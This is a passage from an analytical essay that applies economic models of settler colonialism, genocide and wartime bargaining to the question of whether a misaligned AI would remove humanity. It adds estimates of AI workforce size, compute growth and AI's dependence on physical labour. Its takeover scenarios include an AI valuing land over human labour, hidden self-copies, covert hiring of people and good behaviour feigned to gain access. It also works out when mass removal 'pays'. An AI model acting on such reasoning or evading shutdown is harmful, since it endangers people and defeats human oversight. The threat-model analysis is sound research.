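where N is the whole population and V is the number of winners. A larger winning group has a lower threshold, since it gains more from not sharing. In the example M* is below zero, so even a small massacre would pay.

The victims' productivity enters the model through τ. If people produce more, taxes make up more of the government's revenue, so killing taxpayers costs it more. The main model gives both groups the same productivity, but Esteban and colleagues add in a footnote that a less productive group would be more likely to become the victim.

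The model also implies that if outsiders press a hostile government to treat a minority more fairly, λ rises, and killing can become more attractive than sharing. Esteban and colleagues think something like this happened in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began mass killings in 2003. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer, people expected elections, and productivity was very low. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's roughly 6.5 million people fled their homes.

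Esteban and colleagues tested the model on data for countries and for individual ethnic groups. The published version, *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), reports that both sets of data confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The 2010 version also finds that dictatorship no longer predicts mass killing after adjusting for past killings and other differences between countries. But the tests cover only about 50 episodes since the Second World War. Countries with a lot of oil and diamonds also often have weak governments and long wars, so the correlation is fairly weak evidence that anyone made the calculation the model describes. Most of the episodes were also struggles over an existing state rather than invasions by settlers.

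Applied literally, the model implies that an all-powerful AI would gain nothing by killing people, because it would not have to share anything with them and λ would be zero. But people in the model take nothing from the winners except their share of the revenue. Real people also live on land, grow food on it and use energy. If an AI wanted the land and energy for itself, people's use of them would be like a share that it had to hand over. If machines could build and run power stations and data centres, those would resemble oil wells, which bring in income with little human labour.

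### A worked example

The value of labour and the value of land fit into a single calculation. The figures here are again only an illustration.

A strong side controls a country where a weaker group lives. While the group stays, the strong side takes 15 a year from the group's labour and gets nothing from the land. If the group were gone, the strong side would get 10 a year from the land. It keeps the group where it is, because removing the group would leave it 5 a year worse off even if the removal took no money or effort.

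The strong side then finds substitutes, such as imported workers or machines. They do the same work so cheaply that the group's labour is now worth only 2 a year to the strong side. Removing the group would gain it 10 − 2 = 8 a year. Economists compare a yearly gain with a one-off cost by discounting, which means counting a payment for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 8 a year for ever is worth 8 / 0.05 = 160 today. The strong side gains from removing the group if removal costs less than 160.

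The land is as valuable as before, and the strong side doesn't hate the group any more than it did. It has only found another way to get the work done. This is Wolfe's argument in its simplest form, with the cost of removal added. Native resistance affects that cost. Māori fighters in trenches could make removal more expensive, though they could not make their labour more valuable to the settlers.

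The choice between war and bargaining also depends on who bears the burden of fighting. *Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, argues that white Americans tended to buy native land when local militias had to do the fighting, and went to war more often after the United States had a standing army. With a standing army, the settlers who wanted the land no longer bore most of the burden of taking it.

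The strong side's choice also depends on how patient it is. The gain of 8 a year is worth 80 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but 400 at 2 per cent. Once the group's labour is worth less than its land, a more patient conqueror has more reason to remove the group.

The example leaves out the possibility that a strong side could confine the group to the worst tenth of the land and collect most of the gain, as the United States did with reservations. The strong side might also be wrong about the 2, like the British settlers who didn't know how Aboriginal burning helped their pastures. All of this assumes that the strong side cares only about income.

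### What computing does to the value of human work

The figure of 2 represents what it would cost to replace the group's work. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what determines that cost once AI can do every job. He assumes that computers with enough computing power can do any valuable work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

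Computing is still scarce at any moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another. Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work could produce $3 of something else. An employer would never pay a bookkeeper more than $3 an hour, because using the computer would be cheaper. In Restrepo's notation, the most a worker can earn is A × α, where α is the amount of computing needed to do the worker's job and A is what one more unit of computing would produce elsewhere. People who can do several jobs should choose the one that takes the most computing to replace.

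Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which isn't essential to growth. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and defending and policing the country. Machines eventually do all of these things, although people may work alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, to themselves, but only while their wages stay below the cost of the computing that could replace them.

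Restrepo lists defence and policing as bottlenecks, so the argument also applies to native auxiliaries. An AI with enough computing power and suitable machines would not need human police or human miners.

Some people expect a superintelligence to keep trading with humans because it would always have better things to do than our work. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the old comparison between humans and ants. The idea rests on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Restrepo agrees that human work would keep some value, since it saves computing. But he points out that when one country is much larger, as the AI economy would be, it produces all the goods itself and its costs set the prices.

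Human work would then be a negligible share of all work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of all computation. This is why labour's share of income tends to zero in his model, even though wages do not.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before. A group of workers could always leave the AI economy and produce things the old way, so employers would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn by leaving. The argument works only if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, the workers who left would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that people would still gain overall, because they own the land and would collect the higher rents.

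That reply is reasonable where the law protects human property, but an AI takeover would end that protection. People would then have only their wages, and in the model these could fall below the cost of food. In the worked example, a growing AI economy would bid up the 10 that the land yields, while the cost of computing would hold down the 2.

### Promises that a growing power cannot make

The weaker group in the example could try to buy its safety. If removal cost the strong side 100, its net gain from removal would be 160 − 100 = 60, equivalent to 3 a year for ever. If the group handed over 4 a year on top of the 2 it already supplied, the strong side would do better by leaving it alone. The group would probably be much better off too, if it could produce that much.

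War and removal destroy things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer, which makes it puzzling that wars happen at all. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, bases his case for negotiating with AIs partly on the claim that such bargains usually exist.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states can fail to find a bargain that would avoid war because each side has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. They can also fail because of the commitment problem, in which a side whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep a bargain made today. Fearon found the standard explanation, that no higher authority stops states from fighting, insufficient because it doesn't explain why they fail to find such a bargain.

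An example shows how this can make war rational. Two sides share something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner gets all of it for every remaining period, but the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. One side is declining, with a 0.6 chance of winning if it fights now but only a 0.1 chance after the first period.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period, or 5 in all. If it keeps the peace, the rising side might give it everything in the first period, worth 1, to avoid a war. After that, the rising side would have a 0.9 chance of winning a war and would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period from fighting, so it would never leave the declining side more than 0.2 a period. The declining side can therefore get at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 from peace, so it attacks.

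The rising side can expect only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a period from the war, or 3 in all. A binding agreement that gave the declining side 6 and the rising side 4 would be better for both. The rising side would sign it, but after the first period it could get more by breaking it, and the declining side knows this. Native nations likewise had good reason to doubt the promises in their treaties with the United States.

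The war requires a large, rapid shift in power. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.35, it could get up to 1 + 9 × 0.45 = 5.05 from peace, slightly more than from fighting. A population that can copy itself could produce such a shift.

Useful labour can also solve the commitment problem. Suppose the declining side does work worth 0.3 a period to the rising side, and a war would destroy that work whoever won. The rising side would then leave the declining side up to 0.5 a period to avoid fighting. The declining side could get up to 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 from peace, so it would not attack. The rising side's promise is believable because breaking it would lead to a war that destroyed the work. If cheap substitutes replaced the work, the most the declining side could get from peace would fall back to 2.8.

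Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict that Fearon had treated separately, including wars to stop a rival from growing stronger, attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and disputes over things that will affect future bargaining. Disputes over Native land were often of that last kind, because a people that gave up hunting grounds or a river crossing was weaker in the next negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to governments and finds a significant risk that one state would attack another that was close to building superintelligence.

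These models assume that each side is a single actor that knows the odds and can see them changing. The colonial record often contradicts this. When Ousamequin allied himself with the weakened colony at Plymouth, he could not have known how many English people would follow, and rival native groups often fought on opposite sides. Humans facing an AI that is gaining power might likewise fail to notice the shift, or disagree about it until their chances had already fallen.

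### Thompson's case that superintelligence would spare us

The most optimistic of these models is by Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* is about a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Thompson asks when it would not take everything, under assumptions that get steadily worse for the humans.

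At first humans are strong enough to punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity or computing. Their threat is credible if punishing theft would hurt them less than tolerating it. The AI then buys its zinc, because it would lose more by stealing and being punished.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. The people it robs can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes less from them to discourage this. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

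In the third case people have nowhere to go. A single AI dominates them, but it profits from whatever they produce in future. This is the economist Mancur Olson's argument about dictators, who do better by taxing their subjects every year than by plundering them once. If S is what the AI gets by taking everything this year, s is what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the incentive to work, and T is what it gets each year from a moderate tax, it prefers the tax when

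δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here δ is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. If plunder yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while a tax yields 40 every year, the AI prefers the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. That seems plausible for an AI that is secure in power, but one that expected a rival to delete it next month would have less reason to wait.

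Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing only what they need to live, which would leave nothing worth stealing. A patient enough AI would then pay in advance for the zinc it wanted. Thompson takes the idea from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule. But this assumes that the AI cannot force people to work, as company managers did in the Congo Free State. Thompson does discuss enslavement elsewhere, and argues that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that made them more productive, but the managers in the Congo were not patient.

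Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This is correct within the model because it assumes throughout that the AI wants what people make. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than us at producing zinc might leave that job to us and spend its time on spacecraft. But in Restrepo's model, human work may be worth little when computing is plentiful.

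We can test the argument by dropping the assumption and using the figures from the worked example. A tax on people whose work is worth 2 a year brings in 2 a year. If the AI takes their land instead, its machines use the land to produce 10 a year, and its later income no longer depends on people who have lost the will to work. T is now smaller than s, so S − T is larger than S − s. Since δ is always less than 1, the AI never prefers the tax, however patient it is. Only the one-off cost of removing people might stop it. Patience reverses its role in Thompson's third condition for disaster, because a patient AI counts more future years of gain against that cost.

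Competition among AIs also protects people less once no AI wants what people produce. French and British officials courted the peoples around the Great Lakes because they wanted their furs and warriors. A rival AI that needed neither human goods nor soldiers would have no reason to take in refugees. Rivalry might still help people indirectly, if the AIs were too busy guarding against one another to put much effort into removing people. Thompson cites a related 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI might refrain from seizing everything because it could not trust the other AIs it would have to create to do so.

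Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to what humans own. He argues that it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect, such as through pollution, and that humans could then pay it to stop. But if the AI wanted nothing humans had, it is hard to see what they would pay with. And an AI that does not need human work may still want what humans own, as settlers in Australia wanted Aboriginal land.

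Of the protections Thompson lists, only punishment would work even if human output were worthless, because it depends on what humans can do to the AI. Thompson assumes that punishment fails against an AI far stronger than any government, so it could protect people only while they could still cut off an AI's electricity or computing. Fearon's argument applies to any promise the AI made during that time about how it would behave afterwards.

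## Measurements of AI as a population and a workforce

Researchers have begun to measure factors that affect how soon an AI could do without people. They have fairly good data on how much computing exists and how fast it is growing, rougher estimates of how many workers that computing is equivalent to, and results from testing AI on some kinds of office work. They have much less data on physical work, where AI still needs people most.

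### From chips to workers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that can train a model can also run a great many copies. He based his figures on a forecasting report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. If the first AI able to do any intellectual job takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run, the computing used for training could then run it for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

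This assumes that the company, which may have no money left after training, can pay for the same amount of computing again. But investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much to use it once it worked.

More recent estimates start from real chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips to run its models. Chips rarely work at full speed, but at realistic rates these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably took 100 billion to 600 billion operations. The chips could therefore produce roughly 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

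Epoch AI checked this estimate against ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day, and business customers would bring the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour. The estimated number of workers depends heavily on which figure we use.

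| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 79 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method divides the available computing by the estimated computing of a human brain. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips would match about 100,000 people, and at 10^18, the upper figure Restrepo cites, they would match about 100. This method is less useful for counting workers, because models already do some tasks with far less computing than a brain is estimated to use.

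In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used prices to estimate that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. If OpenAI's 480,000 chips ran around the clock at that rate, they would do the work of about 2.9 million experts on eight-hour days. A few million expert equivalents therefore seems a reasonable guess for one company in 2025.

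The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 31 times what OpenAI was using to run its models, so scaling up the 7 million workers by the same factor gives roughly 220 million if every chip runs models. If only 44 per cent do, as at OpenAI, and the rest are used for training and experiments, the number is just under 100 million. These totals are fairly close to Karnofsky's, but his copies could do any intellectual job, while these workers could do only what models did well in 2025.

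Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers could build from 2025 to the end of 2027. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run, counting one continuously running session of a model as an agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models. Because an agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, this equals the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion workers, roughly the world's population.

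Li and Bye count hours rather than finished work, so an all-night session that fixes no bugs counts as much as one that fixes ten. They also note that agents can work much faster than people, which their comparison does not account for.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal blog 01.me, gives a much lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods is to calculate how many AI employees could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI. This is a sensible way to measure how much AI work people were buying, but an AI that had taken over the chips would not need customers, so the estimates based on hardware are more relevant to what it could do.

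A developer can also run copies faster instead of running more of them. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, projected that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do, but it would be more useful for problems whose steps must be done in order, because adding copies helps less with those. The economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody could find good ways to divide their work and combine the results.

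### How fast the number of copies could grow

Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles every seven months. The settler population of New South Wales was doubling about every six years in the late 1830s, with heavy immigration. The population of Britain's mainland American colonies, including enslaved Africans, doubled about every 23 years between 1700 and 1790. At its recent rate, AI computing capacity would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

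The total stock of computing power probably won't keep growing at its current rate. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has since grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow equally fast and double every nine months.

The figures also include chips that have left the factory but are not yet running. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent interval that spans about a factor of two. An error of that size matters little over several years, because it shifts the date when computing power reaches a given level by less than a year.

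The number of copies can grow faster than raw computing power. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and newer chips are better in all three respects. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Better software adds to this. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They found that the prices of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing had never fallen so fast.

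Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, so other causes account for about a ninefold yearly improvement. If that ninefold improvement came entirely from models needing less computing, and the stock of chips tripled each year as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the number of copies at a fixed level of skill could grow about 26-fold a year. This is an upper estimate, because companies may also have cut their profit margins. Developers also use much of the saving to run better models instead of more copies of old ones.

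Once the available chips are full, running more copies of an AI requires more hardware or more efficient software. An advanced AI chip needs a processor made in one of the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging to join them. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of that memory by value, and a similar share of the packaging, according to Epoch AI. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts' estimate that memory makers will meet only about 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027. Most of their new factories will not open until 2027 or 2028. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

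People also decide whether this growth continues. Settlers in North America kept multiplying after immigration had almost stopped, because they had large families. The stock of AI chips grows only while companies keep investing and workers keep building, and a financial crash or a new law could slow it within a year or two. But if researchers developed software that ran the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips could run ten times as many copies.

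### What the agents can finish alone

The best data on what this workforce can do come from an AI company's use of its own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users.

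The 46 per cent is the agents' success rate on tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give them, not the share of research that OpenAI has automated. Researchers have little reason to hand over work they expect to go badly, so the rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. The trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers who trust the agents more will give them harder tasks, and the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improve.

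The amount of work changed even faster than the success rate. In June 2026, OpenAI's research agents still worked fewer hours than its human researchers. By September, they worked 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

That month the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a system, according to the announcement, an earlier report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours.

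Even a small amount of work that only people can do may limit how much a very large number of copies can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents can do all but 20 hours of the work. If the agents did their share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could go at most five times as fast, however many copies were added. Teaching the agents to do ten of the remaining 20 hours of work would double that maximum speed.

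In November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Those two models lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, but none of the six met the group's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI mostly does research and writing on computers, which models should do comparatively well, so companies outside AI would probably find more gaps in the models' abilities.

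### Physical work

Copying a model multiplies the thinking it can do, but the copies need robots to do physical work. Epoch AI points out that workers have to build each robot in a factory from physical components, so production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities improved overnight.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate their number doubles in eight years, more slowly than the settler population of New South Wales did. Most are arms fixed in place that weld, lift or assemble the same parts all day. Robots with a roughly human shape can move around a workplace built for people, but the research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments at only about 13,000 in 2025. Their numbers are growing much faster than those of industrial robots. In *Estimating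 the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects robots to be only a small part of the AI population in the coming decades.

Robots have one of the advantages of software. When one robot has learned to replace a cable, its maker can load the skill into every other robot of the same design, whereas each human electrician trains for years. Robot production might also speed up a lot if robots became good enough to replace most manual workers. Carmakers make about 90 million vehicles a year, each much heavier than a human-sized robot, and could convert some of their factories to build robots, though people would have to do most of the converting, at least at first.

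AI needs some kinds of human work much more urgently than others. The most urgent is supplying electricity, because chips stop without it. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. People run the power plants, supply the fuel and repair lines after storms. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run for longer without this work, but most rely on the public grid.

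Repairs are less urgent. Meta reported in 2024 that, over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times. Faults in the chips or their memory caused more than 200 of these interruptions. Software restarted the training almost every time without much help from engineers, but it could not replace broken parts. If each of those faults had ruined one chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year, and without repairs half would have failed in a little over seven years. Many such faults clear after a restart, so the chips might last longer than that. The cooling system might fail sooner, and one failed pump can shut down many chips at once.

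Making chips is probably the hardest work for an AI to take over, though it could do without new ones for years. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a huge network of suppliers and takes months to install. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed production at its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers there to install its equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

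Mining can be highly automated and still require human workers. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains that its staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company also needs mechanics at the mines to service the vehicles.

A self-sufficient AI economy would not have to replace everyone who works today. Most workers produce things machines don't need, such as food, housing and care. The AI would need power, spare parts, some mines and factories, and a way to defend them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many robots that would take. If power and repair were enough for the first few years, the number might be far smaller than the human workforce.

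Until it had those robots, an AI could pay people to do physical work for it, or give them orders through a company they believed humans were running. An electrician, for example, can make a repair without knowing who is paying for it. But people could refuse to do the work if they found out what it was for.

### Who controls the copies

The estimates of AI workers add together agents that are largely unconnected. Li and Bye's hundreds of millions of agents would run on models from several companies and follow instructions from many thousands of employers. They would be a single population, as settlers were, only if they shared goals and could coordinate. Copies of one misaligned model might meet both conditions, since they start with the same training. Agents built on rival models might not, and their owners could use some of them to watch the others.

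None of these figures measures the agents' goals. A model that aimed to help its users and one that aimed to take over when it had the chance could both complete 46 per cent of their tasks. The second might even do better work, if that made people more willing to give it access to their computers.

For now, every copy runs on a chip that some person, company or government owns and can switch off. Ownership is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. A government that decided to shut down most of the AI computing in its territory would know where to find much of it.

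People would have to detect misaligned AI copies before they could respond to them. Karnofsky argued that such copies could hide their activity on a company's own servers, or recruit people to rent servers for them elsewhere. Several groups have tested whether AI agents can set up copies of themselves without help, and newer models have generally got further than older ones. Hidden copies would still use chips that other people want. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so owners have a commercial reason to notice when their chips are doing work nobody has paid for.

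The same demand makes shutting AI down more disruptive. In 2023 a government could have shut down every large AI model and caused mostly inconvenience. If agents do as much work by the end of 2027 as Li and Bye think the hardware will allow, a shutdown would stop part of the work of hospitals, banks and power companies, so officials would want to be very sure of the danger before ordering one.

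## Is self-copying AI more like settlers or a small band?

If an AI turned against people soon, it would still depend on some of them, as Cortés did, but it could copy itself faster than any settler population has grown. Writers looking for historical precedents have compared AI to conquerors, settlers, immigrants and mercenaries.

### Conquerors and new arrivals

The economist James Miller draws on both settlers and small bands. His catalogue of historical precedents for what could go wrong with superintelligence, published in January 2026, lists British Australia alongside Cortés, Pizarro and the Norman conquest of England. He uses Australia to illustrate the gap in power, since the settlers treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible and a superintelligence might treat parliaments and courts the same way. Cortés is his example of a small starting force.

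These cases all support Miller's point that a more capable newcomer can end up making the decisions, but they differ in what happened to everyone else. After 1066 the Normans took nearly all the English lords' land but left most of the peasants farming it, because they lived off the peasants' rents and labour. Outside the north, which William the Conqueror's army laid waste, a peasant family could expect to be in the same village fifty years later, unlike an Aboriginal family in sheep country.

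In an earlier essay, Miller drew a more specific lesson from Cortés, who was competing with other Spaniards. The governor of Cuba tried to cancel Cortés's expedition and in 1520 sent around a thousand men to arrest him. Cortés beat them in a night attack and recruited most of the survivors. Miller argues that an AI with rivals could face similar pressure. If it waits until it can win alone, another AI may win first, so it may strike early, while it still needs human allies.

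Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers the European arrival in North America as the precedent. In reply to the argument that past technologies have not increased conflict between people, so AI probably won't either, he imagines Native Americans reasoning that basket weaving had worked out well for them, so the arrival of Europeans would too. He thinks of advanced AI as a new intelligent species, and Europeans were at least a new lineage in North America. He means future AI rather than today's chatbots. His *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short introduction for a general audience, describes an AI that someone could give starting capital and ask to found a company.

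Byrnes grants that the two arrivals differ in many ways. Like Kokotajlo's example of the conquistadors, his refutes a bad inference but doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The person he was arguing with replied that people design AI, whereas natural selection made Europeans competitive. That would be a strong reply if designers could reliably choose an AI's goals, but a misaligned AI is by definition one whose designers failed to give it the goals they intended.

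### Immigrants and mercenaries

In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, separates two changes that AI brings. One is a huge supply of cheap thinking, which until lately came almost entirely from human brains. The other is a crowd of "new guys", her term for beings that have goals and act on them. A dog is a guy too, but it commands so little thinking that it hardly affects human affairs. Until now, people could make more guys who mattered only by having children, so the newcomers arrived slowly and had much in common with everyone else. AI companies can make new guys very easily, and nobody knows very well what these new guys value.

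Grace thinks either change alone probably wouldn't threaten extinction, and that cheap thinking might be wonderful. She worries about both happening at once, because most of the new thinking would then probably belong to the newcomers. Similarly, in colonial history, planters in Fiji controlled the labour of indentured workers, while settlers in Australia controlled their own labour and used it to build their own society.

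Another post by Grace, *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026), compares AI to immigration as immigration's strongest opponents imagine it. In their picture, newcomers with different values work cheaply, put the locals out of work, gain influence and end up in control, while half the locals befriend and help them. Grace takes no position on whether this is fair to human immigrants. She thinks AI would be worse, since human immigrants share human nature and can't work for next to nothing or arrive in anything like the same numbers.

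*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) treats the two as basically one issue. The colonial record partly supports this. Indigenous people were in more danger once newcomers had no use for their work, but they lost their land only where the newcomers also wanted it and could take it. Mass unemployment would remove one protection, but whether extinction followed would depend on whether AI also wanted what people have and could take it.

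The historian Yuval Noah Harari also warned of AI immigrants at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He predicted that they would take jobs, change every country's culture and be politically disloyal, since most would probably answer to a company or government in the United States or China (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons, able to own property and run companies without human directors.

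Later in the session, Harari told a story about fifth-century Britain, which he called part myth and part history. King Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. They won, then took over the country because they saw that it was rich and its people were weak and disunited. The mercenaries resemble a misaligned AI because they had stopped obeying anyone. Harari's other comparison, to an immigrant loyal to Washington or Beijing, describes a different danger, in which AI gives some people power over others.

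Gildas, a sixth-century British monk, wrote the oldest account of the mercenaries. He says they arrived in three ships, and a larger group followed once news of their success reached home. They complained about their rations, then rebelled. Ancient DNA gives some support to the idea that many people followed them. A team led by Joscha Gretzinger reported in 2022 that people buried in early medieval eastern England got as much as three-quarters of their ancestry from across the North Sea. If Gildas was roughly right, a small hired band turned into settlers.

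Egypt's sultans bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe, and trained them as cavalrymen called *mamluks*, who had no family or local ties except to the court. When the sultan died in 1249 during a war against crusaders, the mamluks controlled the main army. They killed his heir and ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. But they never brought a people of their own to farm the Nile valley. They lived off taxes on Egyptian farmers, so they needed the farmers to stay. A ruler who invites a powerful force in can lose the country to it, but what happens to the population afterwards depends on whether the new rulers have another workforce.

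Veracini's *Settler Colonialism* distinguishes settlers, who found a new political order and carry their own sovereignty with them, from other migrants, who join an existing order. Neither immigrants nor mercenaries are settlers in the theorists' sense. Today's AI agents are like the other migrants, since they work under human laws and for human employers.

AIs that can copy themselves would be hard to treat as ordinary immigrants for long. In *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a rich man who makes a million AI duplicates in time to register them for the November elections. To prevent this, Schwitzgebel considers making new AI citizens wait about seven years before voting, as immigrants often do before they can apply for citizenship. But if the number of copies doubled every seven months, as AI computing capacity has recently, there would be about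 4,000 times as many by the time the first ones could vote.

### The comparison point by point

These groups differ mainly in how they grow, who works for them and who can stop them. The table describes typical cases, and the last column describes current AI.

| | Settlers | Small conquering band | Immigrants | Imported labourers | Self-copying AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers at the start | About 100 to 1,000 | About 170 to 1,000 | Few compared with the locals | Few, but sometimes a majority later | Equivalent to millions of office workers |
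| Growth | Immigration and large families | Native allies and some reinforcements | Limited by the host country | As many as employers buy or recruit | Copying, limited by hardware |
| Source of labour | Themselves and imported workers | Native people | Themselves, in the local economy | Themselves, for an employer | Copies for thinking, people for most physical work |
| Need for local knowledge | High at first, then low | High | High for the first few years | Moderate | Low for anything written down, high for particular sites |
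| What they want there | Land | Treasure, tribute and labour | Work or safety | Often had no choice about coming | Unknown, but needs energy, chips and sites |
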